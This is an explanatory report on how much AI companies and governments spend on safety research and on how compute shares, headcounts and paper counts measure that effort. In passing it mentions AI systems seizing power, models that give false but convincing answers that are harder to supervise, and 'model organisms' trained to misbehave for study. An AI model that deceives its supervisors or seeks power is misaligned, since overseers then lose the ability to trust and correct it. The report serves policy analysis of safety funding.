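The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is best placed to check the company's figures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the committee as overseeing decisions on whether a model's protections are good enough. Its members include Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the US government's AI institute (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). Christiano thinks the risk of AI systems seizing power is exceptionally high, which gives him a strong reason to ask how much computing power goes to safety. The committee has not published that figure.

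### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The OpenAI Foundation made the largest charitable pledge in the field, promising $25 billion when OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, but it set no timetable. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year; at $1 billion a year, the full sum would take 25 years to pay out.

Most of the Foundation's wealth is its OpenAI stake, which was worth about $130 billion when it pledged the $25 billion. It will probably have to sell shares or borrow against them to give that much away, so the safety research it pays for will depend on OpenAI's commercial success. The Foundation also has to oversee OpenAI's safety decisions, including ones that could reduce the value of its own shares.

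Only part of the money is for AI safety. The original pledge covered health and "AI resilience", and the plan for the first $1 billion added jobs and community programmes. AI resilience means preparing society for the risks of AI, so it includes work such as biosecurity as well as research on the models themselves. The Foundation did not say how it would divide the money, so it could keep its promise by spending a tenth of the first $1 billion on AI safety research, or 1 per cent. A tenth would be $100 million, ten times CAISI's regular annual budget. One per cent would be $10 million, not much more than OpenAI's single grant to Britain's Alignment Project.

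OpenAI's non-profit arm has little history of giving on this scale. It paid out $7.6 million in 2024, so $1 billion in a year would be more than 130 times as much. Its first big programme after that was a $50 million fund for community organisations, which had awarded about $40 million by the end of 2025. Those grants have little to do with AI safety.

Outsiders will eventually be able to check whether the Foundation spent the $1 billion, because American charities file public tax returns that list their grants. The returns appear many months after the spending, so a complete account of the year to March 2027 may not be available until 2028. The full $25 billion commitment is harder to check because it has no deadline.

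### Anthropic's delay and staff moves

Anthropic has been less specific than OpenAI about how much it devotes to safety. Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that the company had "always devoted a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and telling the public about them, but he gave no number (Amodei, 2026). One estimate puts safety's share of Anthropic's compute at 6 per cent, but Amodei's "efforts" also include public information and campaigning for regulation.

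In August, Anthropic saw no need to follow OpenAI in pausing training, but it changed course in the autumn. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out ideas for legislation and described steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The company has delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. If the improvements fall short in January, Anthropic plans to wait longer, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*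 (2026).

Anthropic is also moving staff to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already switched to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, are now following them. Most of those who moved earlier came from the teams that make models more capable or run them. If each of the 100 costs Anthropic $1 million a year, which is a guess, the latest move is worth about $100 million a year. Like OpenAI's 5 to 10 per cent, though, this is a shift in resources, and Anthropic has not said how many people worked on safety before or how long the newcomers will stay.

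Much of the new work is on security. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and has built tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These measures make dangerous models harder to steal, but don't make them behave better. Two of the other changes are closer to long-term safety research. Anthropic is revising its training data and training tasks to improve alignment, and before adopting a major new training method, it now assesses whether the method would make models less safe or harder to monitor.

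For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use the model in research meant to make the next one more capable. Security and safety researchers can work with the model during those two weeks if Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use. Mynavi News describes the measure as a trial. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days after any large advance.

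A delay can help safety research even if the company spends no more on it, because researchers get more time, as in Gan's model. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he wrote of "costly delays" and said Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. But Anthropic had kept updating its top models, Mythos and Fable, in recent months, so the pause does not seem to cover every release.

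Outsiders have trouble checking the delay because they never saw the original schedule. A company whose preparations were running late could announce a six-week safety delay without losing any time. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and Amodei says no incident forced the decision. The people who could confirm the delay are the embedded evaluators, outside specialists whom Anthropic promised in September to give much the same access as its employees. Amodei says they have begun work. In a critical commentary, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

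Anthropic's stock market listing gives it another way to publish a firm figure for its safety spending. The company filed its prospectus in October 2026, according to thezvi's *AI #192*, and its shares began trading on 19 November. American securities law penalises companies that mislead investors, so a safety budget in a prospectus or annual report would be more reliable than one in a blog post. But accounting rules don't require companies to report safety research separately from other research and development. The share sale raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, so Anthropic can afford a large safety budget. One per cent of that sum would be $810 million.

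Investors also have reasons to resist such spending. HeadTopics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*, a summary of press coverage, says the prospectus shows that new models bring in most of AI companies' revenue. If so, each delay in releasing a model postpones the company's main source of growth.

### Joint funds for outside researchers

Companies' cash grants are much smaller than these internal shifts and easier to track. The oldest joint fund is the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It started that October with a little over $10 million from the four companies and several charitable donors. Even if the companies had supplied all of it, they would have paid about $2.5 million each on average.

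The fund has given grants to independent researchers in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and the testing of AI agents. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first, but the Forum, the companies' own association, took over in 2025. This is a weakness because the fund supports research that may show the companies' products to be unsafe.

Britain's Alignment Project avoids that problem because the AI Security Institute, not the companies, chooses the projects. OpenAI's $7.5 million makes up about a fifth of the total, but the published figures do not show how much each of the other companies gave. The project has already chosen research to fund, so this money has come closer to producing results than most of what companies have promised. The money is also a very small part of what the companies spend. If a leading model costs $300 million to develop, OpenAI's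 grant would cover 2.5 per cent of that cost.

### What a model credit costs the giver

Some of the largest contributions to outside bodies come as model credits, including the offer of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic to Britain's new biosecurity laboratory. A credit's cost to the company depends on how busy its computers are. When the company has spare capacity, the extra use costs it little more than electricity, because it has already paid for the chips and for training the model. When every chip is busy, it has to turn away paying customers to honour the credit, which then costs it nearly the full price. If, for example, £1 of use costs 40p to supply, including a share of the cost of the chips, and the laboratory uses half of the £200 million, the companies would spend £40 million.

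Credits can still be worth £100 million to a biologist who would otherwise have paid that much for the same use, whatever they cost the companies. But these credits tie the work to two suppliers and let those companies control what the models will do. Commercial models often refuse questions about dangerous biology, so a biosecurity laboratory may need special permission as well as credits. Only the laboratory or the companies could show how much of the offer it uses, and it is too early for either to have done so.

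OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access to its models for cyber defence, so that organisations can find weaknesses in their systems before attackers do. This figure is even harder to interpret because users may still pay part of the price. If OpenAI charged half price and counted the discount as its contribution, users would pay $1 billion alongside the $1 billion subsidy. Some of them might not have bought access at full price, so the scheme could increase OpenAI's revenue.

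The promise is more than 130 times as large as OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, but it does less for long-term safety research. Defenders will use the models to fix faults in bank, hospital and government systems. This could prevent serious harm, including from AI-assisted attacks, but it won't teach anyone how to control more capable models.

It is equally unclear how much Nvidia's pledge of $250 million in computing power for British researchers will cost the company. But the pledge has a yearly schedule, so anyone can check after a year whether $50 million worth has arrived, which isn't possible with the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment.

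### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

None of these four companies appears to have promised a budget, a share of its compute or a number of staff for safety research. Google DeepMind has run safety teams for years and publishes much of their work. In December 2025 it agreed to expand its joint research with Britain's AI Security Institute, which includes sharing models, data and ideas. This could be very useful to the institute, which otherwise sees little of how frontier models work internally. But Google DeepMind didn't specify how much access or staff time it would provide, so nobody can measure how much of the promise it has kept.

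Microsoft has paid into the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, but has no known target for its own safety research. HeadTopics reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, recently described safety and alignment work as the only thing that matters. Microsoft has not published figures showing whether its spending has changed to match.

Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in 2024, after the others had set up the AI Safety Fund. It has released research and tools that help developers filter harmful content, though these mainly deal with faults in current products. xAI, now also known as SpaceXAI, has published a safety framework but has no known funding programme for outside safety researchers. Meta, xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord deals with internal controls and outside auditors,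 so a company could follow it fully without paying for new research.

Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have joined calls for AI development to slow down, according to Newsroom America, but this doesn't commit either company to hire safety researchers. The lack of a target doesn't show that a company spends little on safety. Google DeepMind may well devote more to long-term safety research than a competitor that announced a percentage and missed it.

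## How is spending on safety research measured and compared?

People compare spending on AI safety research by money, compute share, headcount or publications. Each measure is usually expressed as a fraction of some larger total. Most misleading comparisons come from changing either what counts as safety work or which total it is divided by, without saying so.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Who can see the data | How it can mislead |
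|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Funds for safety research | The number of years, or a larger budget | Anyone, for most governments; usually only the company, for its own spending | Totals often include other work or leave out the period |
| Compute share | Computing time for safety work | Computing time for research, or for everything | The company and any auditor it lets in | The same work gives a different share of each total |
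| Headcount | People who work on safety | All staff, or all research staff | The company; outsiders have to estimate | Job titles hide part-time work, and AI agents don't appear |
| Publications | Papers about safety | All AI papers in the same collection | Anyone | Unpublished work is missing, and a minor paper counts as much as a major one |

### Putting two budgets on one footing

Britain's Spending Review gave the AI Security Institute £240 million, but the annual figure depends on the period assumed. Over three years it is £80 million a year, a third more than the £60 million a year over four. Four years is the better assumption because the wider programme that includes the money runs for four.

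Comparing the institute with its American counterpart, CAISI, also requires an exchange rate. At $1.34 to the pound, the institute's £60 million budget is about $80 million. CAISI's budget could be put at $10 million (what Congress provided), about $15 million (with a year's share of its loan) or $28 million (what the administration requested for 2027). The table shows how many times larger the British budget is than each figure.

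| British budget per year | CAISI at $10 million | CAISI at $15 million | CAISI at $28 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 million (four-year reading) | 8.0 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| £66 million (reported annual budget) | 8.8 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| £80 million (three-year reading) | 10.7 | 7.1 | 3.8 |

Transformer's "almost six times" matches the middle cell. Leaving out the loan gives "almost nine times", and also assuming a three-year settlement gives "almost eleven". All three figures are arithmetically correct, but a ratio of eight or nine is the fairest for regular funding, because the loan is temporary and Congress has not approved the $28 million.

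Even that ratio overstates the difference in what the two bodies can do. The British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, a much smaller gap than the one in money. It may pay more per person, but it also gives grants to outside researchers, which don't add to its own staff. The ratios also depend on exchange rates. If the pound fell by 10 per cent, every ratio in the table would fall by 10 per cent, even if staffing at both institutes stayed the same.

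Inflation reduces what a fixed multi-year budget can buy. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, £60 million in the fourth year will buy about as much as £55 million in the first. A government can therefore keep a promise of level funding while the institute it funds has to shrink.

Some comparisons divide safety funding by a larger budget instead of by a number of years. Britain's institute gets 12 per cent of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, whereas safety gets about 0.2 per cent of India's national AI programme. The comparison is reasonable because both programmes also pay for computing power and support for industry. But Britain funds AI through bodies outside the plan too, such as ARIA, so 12 per cent is not safety's share of all Britain's public spending on AI.

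Private investment is far larger than any of these budgets. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised $81 billion, about a thousand times the British institute's annual budget and about 8,000 times CAISI's. The comparison gives a fair idea of how easily one company can outbid a government for staff and chips.

Anthropic raised the $81 billion once and can spend it over many years, while the institute receives its budget annually. Some of the $81 billion will pay for safety research, and much of the rest will pay for serving customers. Finding a fault in a model costs far less than building the model, so a testing institute doesn't need to match the budget of the company it tests. The comparison therefore doesn't show that society spends a thousand times more on making AI powerful than on making it safe. Comparisons with investment across the whole industry have the same problems on a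 larger scale.

### Anthropic's 6 per cent

OpenAI has promised shares of its computing power to safety research but has not published how much it used. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety.

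Anthropic's estimate counted alignment, interpretability and evaluations as safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Most of that is long-term safety research, although an evaluation can also be a routine check on a model about to go on sale. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that work advancing safety and capability equally was counted as capability, which is why Anthropic called the estimate conservative.

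Anthropic also warned against treating compute as a full measure of effort. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, and that it usually needs less computing power than training a large model. A team of theorists could do important work and add little to the 6 per cent figure.

Data from a single week also can't show whether the week Anthropic chose was typical. Training a new model takes a lot of computing power for weeks or months, so safety's share will drop when a large run starts and recover when it ends. Anthropic expects its figures to change if AI developers agree to slow down.

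Anthropic gave a second figure of about 12 per cent for research by AI agents. If that is safety's share of the agents' compute, the agents can't have used more than half of all research compute, because 12 per cent of a half already accounts for safety's overall share of 6 per cent. If they used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining three-quarters would be 4 per cent.

Press reports disagreed on what the 12 per cent meant. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research for any purpose. Soni, BusinessToday and Infobae took it as safety's share of AI-driven research, which is more likely to be right. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 per cent of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring".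 That wording widens the denominator from research to everything the company runs, and narrows the numerator from safety research to monitoring.

### How the denominator changes the share

The computing power that customers use affects a compute share most. The table shows a hypothetical company that always gives safety research 3 units of computing power.

| Situation | All research, including safety | Customers | Safety's share of research | Safety's share of everything |
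|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 50 | 6% | 3% |
| Customer use triples | 50 | 150 | 6% | 1.5% |
| A large training run doubles research compute | 100 | 50 | 3% | 2% |
| Half of research compute moves to customers | 25 | 75 | 12% | 3% |

In the last row, safety's share of research doubles although safety researchers have no more computing power than before. The company has cut capability research, which may give them more time, but it hasn't funded any extra experiments. The share of research shows how a company balances safety against capability, while the share of everything shows how large its safety spending is relative to the whole business.

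Nobody can rank Anthropic's 6 per cent against the "at least 20 per cent" of computing resources that OpenAI's chief executive promised in 2024. Anthropic measured a share of research compute in one week, whereas OpenAI promised a share of a total that it never published, for safety work of any kind.

A company could defend several figures for safety's share of its computing power, depending on whether it counts monitoring as safety work and whether it divides by all compute or only research compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes regular public reports on how companies use their compute, and illustrates them with an invented company. It uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research, 4 per cent for other research, 4 per cent for automatic checks on misuse and 21 per cent for customers, and leaves 7 per cent idle. If all the "other research"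 is safety research, safety's share is 4 per cent of all compute or about 6 per cent of research compute. Counting the misuse checks as safety work raises the share to 8 per cent of all compute, or to 11 per cent of research compute if the checks also count as research.

Percentages also don't show the absolute amount of computing power, which determines what experiments researchers can run. Outsiders can sometimes estimate a company's total. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* converted OpenAI's published electricity capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It estimated that Anthropic had far fewer at the end of 2025, but probably more than 1 million. If Anthropic had 1 million and used half of them for research, 6 per cent of its research computing power would be 30,000 chips, a small part of the company's capacity but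 a very large amount for a university.

Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). This is true of total compute, since chips and power stations are hard to hide, but much less true of how that compute is split between safety and capability work. A chip running a safety experiment looks the same from outside as one training the next model, so checking the split requires access to the company's records.

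### Counting people

Headcount captures the human expertise that a compute share leaves out, but it is the hardest of the four measures for outsiders to check. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March that the people focused on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", or up to a few hundred people on a large airliner. This gives an idea of scale but is too imprecise to compare companies or show changes from year to year.

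The estimate is already out of date for Anthropic because of its staff moves in the autumn. How much those moves raised its safety headcount depends on whether security engineers count as safety staff.

Researchers who spend only part of their time on safety are harder to count. Suppose a company has 1,000 research staff, of whom 60 work only on safety and another 200 spend a tenth of their time on it. The share working on safety is 6 per cent if only the safety team is counted and 26 per cent if everyone who contributes is. Adding up their time gives the equivalent of 80 full-time people, or 8 per cent, which is the fairest figure, but outsiders can't work it out from job titles.

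AI agents are making headcount less informative. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. If a safety researcher directs 50 agents and a capability researcher directs 500, a headcount will show one person on each side. Compute share reflects the difference, so a headcount is now incomplete without a compute figure.

### Counting publications

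Anyone can count publications, but the results vary widely. Georgetown University researchers found that safety accounted for 2 per cent of AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). The share was 5 per cent for papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, and 1 per cent for Chinese papers. In a newer count of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, safety's share was 0.3 per cent in 2019 and 8.3 per cent in 2026.

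The figures of 2 and 8 per cent do not show that safety's share quadrupled. The Georgetown researchers searched a database of 260 million scholarly articles on all subjects for papers that experts would consider highly relevant to AI safety, which they defined broadly to include problems such as bias. They then compared the number of these papers with AI research in general.

The conference count covers 55,794 accepted papers. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract into one of four groups: safety of frontier systems, including misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Only the first group counts as safety, which excludes much of what the Georgetown researchers would have accepted.

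| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

From 2019 to 2022, the conference count averages about 0.7 per cent, well below Georgetown's 2 per cent for a similar period, as expected given its narrower definition. The high figure for 2026 therefore reflects real growth in work on frontier systems at these conferences. It does not measure change in AI research as a whole, most of which appears elsewhere.

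Errors by the language model probably don't explain the growth. Even if all nine of the safety papers counted in 2019 were mistakes, the same error rate would account for only about 40 of the 999 counted in 2026. The error rate may have risen, though, because researchers who want to improve a product now often use words such as "alignment" in their abstracts.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, the Georgetown group behind the 2 per cent figure, has since counted English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024. American organisations contributed to 11,829 of them, or 21 per cent, which implies a world total of about 56,000. Chinese organisations contributed to 6,772. American output grew by 66 per cent over the period and Chinese output by 365 per cent. Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 to 370 in the same years. A broad definition includes older fields that were already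 large in 2019, so counts based on it grow more slowly.

Publication counts can be a poor measure of safety effort at the frontier. The Observatory's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, with 93 articles, and the Chinese search company Baidu, in last place with 76, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Bosch has good reasons to study the safety of AI in cars and machinery, but it is an unlikely source of research on controlling systems more capable than today's.

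Paper counts are also a poor guide to who funded the research. Of the 954 conference papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a known link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. Most of the growth came from researchers without such a link, whose salaries come from ordinary university budgets. Specialist funders therefore aren't responsible for the whole 8.3 per cent.

### Companies' own publications

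Measuring safety research as a share of a company's own publications leaves much of the most important work out of the total, because companies keep most of their capability research secret. A company could raise that share by publishing less about how it makes its models more powerful.

One analyst gave a language model the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 posts from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and asked how likely each was to be about safety. By this measure, the share of safety work had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen clearly at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that the count left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where much of its safety work appears. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its share. The analyst had already warned that the link between these counts and real effort was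 doubtful, and the results can't be used to rank the three companies.

Counting papers is more useful for finding gaps. One study covered 80 papers on safe AI development that the same three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorted the papers into nine approaches and considered whether each company would have commercial or legal reasons to do more. Three areas had few or no papers and weak incentives: safety among many interacting AI systems, systems designed to be safe from the outset, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the fault.

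Two of these also have few conference papers. Of 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 45 were about interacting systems and 5 about model organisms, compared with 657 on interpretability. Some of this work may appear under other headings or only on blogs. Still, a public funder with £1 million to give would learn more from these gaps than from any company's overall share.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also compares companies, by grading them with a set of indicators and an independent review panel. Unlike a count of papers, a panel's grades can take quality into account. But a grade can't be converted into an amount of money or a number of chips, so it can't show whether a company has kept a funding promise.

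### Work that helps both safety and the product

All four measures depend on deciding what counts as safety research, and much of the work that might count can improve both safety and performance. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers can make harmful answers less likely, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, which customers will pay for. Better methods for checking an AI system's reasoning may both catch deception and provide a better signal for training the next model.

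Dean and Larsen would count compute as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability. Judging by its rule for ties, Anthropic appears to be more generous, counting work that mainly helps safety as safety work even if it also helps the product a little. Suppose that, out of 100 units of research compute, 3 help only safety, 3 mainly help safety, 4 help both equally and 90 mainly help capability. Safety's share is 3 per cent under Dean and Larsen's rule, 6 per cent under Anthropic's apparent rule, and 10 per cent if the company counts everything with a substantial safety benefit.

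In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) seek a definition that laws or voluntary agreements could use to limit capability research. They expect companies to relabel their work to get around the limits, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. The simplest rule without loopholes would treat everything an AI company does as capability work. They reject it partly because they think companies should be free to spend their remaining computing power on safety.

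This approach is better suited to limiting capability research than to measuring safety research. It treats work that uses little computing power as negligible, which makes sense if the aim is to slow down training. But for a funder of safety research, a theoretical result that took little computing power could be the most valuable work. A strict rule also makes a company look worse for doing safety research that happens to be useful, even though companies are most likely to adopt useful methods.

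Alignment training, which often improves the product too, accounts for 457 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count. Excluding this one category would lower safety's share over the whole period from 4.2 to 3.4 per cent.

Measuring results instead of effort is also unreliable, because scores on safety tests can rise without any safety research. For example, a company might report that its latest model scores 20 points higher on a test of truthfulness. If the test consists of factual questions, a larger model will do better because it knows more. Critics call it "safetywashing" to present such a gain as progress on safety. One check is to compare scores across many models. If truthfulness scores rise almost exactly in line with scores on general knowledge and reasoning, the test adds little information about safety. The gain may still be good for users, since a model that makes fewer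 mistakes is safer in some respects, but it isn't evidence that safety spending achieved anything.

### What a comparable disclosure would contain

Outsiders currently depend on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown's CSET, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". Evidence on safety spending is no better. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish measurements like its own, but there is no standard method for doing so.

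Dean and Larsen describe such a method in detail. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, when, on which type of chip and for how long. It would convert the different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs into categories and estimate how much capacity was idle. It would then publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion rates and an estimate of its errors. An outside auditor would check the result.

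One proposal is for companies to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the non-capability category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. This would be a strong check on large-scale mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capability research, the sample would include at least one such project about 96 per cent of the time. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45 per cent. The auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description.

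To measure safety spending, the report would need a separate safety category with a published definition, because "non-capability research" is defined only by what it excludes and could include narrow work on products. Work that serves both safety and another purpose should have its own line, so readers can decide whether to count it. The report should give absolute amounts as well as percentages, and include full-time-equivalent staff and cash grants to outsiders, which compute figures omit. It should also separate long-term safety research from monitoring and security, because otherwise a company could meet a research target by checking its customers' messages.

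False figures need to carry a penalty, so Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put the report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it to financial filings or a stronger law. They don't think their basic method would withstand a determined attempt to cheat, for example by running work on another company's chips. They believe auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent with extra safeguards. They say in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that they are not very confident in any particular detail.

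An error of that size would be tolerable for a limit on capability research, which takes up most of the compute in their example. But if the error meant 6 per cent of all compute, the estimate would be useless for safety research, whose true share might be only 4 per cent. Claims about safety research are easier to audit, because the auditor needs only the company's total compute and the jobs it has labelled as safety, which are few enough to examine closely. A limit on capability research is harder to enforce because the auditor has to search everything else the company runs for hidden capability work.

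## How much safety research would be enough?

Nobody can say how much research would make advanced AI safe, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. People who call current commitments inadequate therefore judge them by other standards, such as a fixed share of research budgets, a limit on capability research, or the value of the lives at stake. Some critics doubt that more money would make AI much safer.

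### A third of research budgets

The best-known target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper, published in *Science* in May 2024, has 25 authors, including leading AI researchers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

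They argue that larger models will not solve the safety problems by themselves. For example, a more capable system can be better at producing false but convincing answers, which makes it harder to supervise. They also think more research may bring progress because researchers have done comparatively little work on many of these problems, and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

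These are good reasons to spend much more than companies do now, but they don't show why the share should be a third instead of a fifth or a half. The paper doesn't calculate the figure, and supports it only by remarking that a third would be comparable to what companies and funders spend on capabilities. The paper also expresses uncertainty about whether technical work can solve the problems in time, so a company could meet the target and still build something dangerous.

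The one-third target also covers much more than long-term safety research, including work on bias, tests for dangerous capabilities and defences against AI-enabled attacks, so it can't be compared directly with the 6 per cent of research compute that Anthropic reported. But the 6 per cent is a useful starting point for estimating how the target would affect capability research. If a company raised safety's share of its research compute from 6 per cent to a third, capability research would lose about 29 per cent of its compute. Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, capability research would regain the lost compute in about three months, and would stay about three months behind where it would otherwise have been.

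Three months could be a company's whole lead over an American competitor. If every American company accepted the target, the remaining worry would be China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They learn from American models and reuse methods that American companies have proven. A slower American industry would give them less to copy, so in the article's forecast, limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

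No frontier developer has publicly adopted the one-third target. OpenAI's promise of at least 20 per cent of its computing resources comes closest, though it is a share of a different total. Governments are further from the target. A third of the budget for India's national AI programme would be about 34.6 billion rupees, 169 times what the programme sets aside for safe and trusted AI. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because the programme also pays for things other than research.

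### A share that rises with capability

A fixed share requires a company to spend the same proportion on safety research whether its models are harmless or dangerous. Bengio and colleagues wanted other rules to tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and to relax if progress slowed, but they didn't apply this approach to their spending target.

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, has since proposed a target that does depend on capability. Companies would devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one scale, and the share would keep rising after that. ptd puts GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of the Binance hack described below, at 169.

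The 25 per cent comes from nuclear power, where ptd's low estimate is that safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital costs. The score of 205 appears to come from a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion, and the damage from what is arguably the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. Chernobyl did roughly 120 to 230 times as much damage, which is seven or eight doublings. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, because 5 points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. Starting from 169, seven or eight doublings give a score of 204 to 209.

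ptd calls this assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate. A model that can work on its own for twice as long won't necessarily do twice the damage, especially if defenders use equally good models. The nuclear comparison is weak too. Power companies spend the money on protections that engineers already know how to build, such as containment buildings and backup cooling. The closest equivalent in AI is security and monitoring, whereas much long-term safety research is an attempt to find protections that don't yet exist.

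The trigger may also come too late. According to ptd, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model places AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210, only one more doubling after 205. ptd admits that asking for 25 per cent at that point "seems like a bad joke" compared with plans that would limit capability research to less than a fifth of compute. ptd's political defence is that companies might accept a modest, specific demand, which would set a precedent for stronger ones.

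Gan's model instead implies that companies should do more of their safety research early, relative to the compute they give customers, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. The exception is when safety research becomes much more productive as models improve. That could well happen, since some dangerous behaviour may be impossible to study until more capable models exhibit it. The case for a rising share therefore depends partly on how much of today's research will still apply to later systems.

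In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose tying the shift in resources to risk instead of a general capability score. They would first define when AI systems that do AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a system crossed that threshold, companies would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This requires little if the danger never appears, but someone has to notice in time that a system has crossed the threshold, and companies would have to build up safety research when they had the least time to do it.

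### Limiting capability research

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, focuses on how much capability research society can tolerate. In an example by Dean and Larsen, a company cuts capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute. The 66 per cent includes a small amount of customer use that feeds back into training.

Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 per cent. If idle capacity and checks on misuse stay the same, the remaining 14 percentage points go to other research, raising its share from 4 to 18 per cent. That would be almost half of all research compute, more than the one-third target requires. But the company could also obey the 20 per cent limit by giving all the freed compute to customers, without funding any extra safety work.

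A limit on capability research works better when combined with a minimum for safety research. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, along with limits on which models companies may use for research and a monthly ceiling on risk. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that audited reports on compute should come first, because a company could evade almost any such limit by using unmonitored compute. He says he has medium confidence in this argument.

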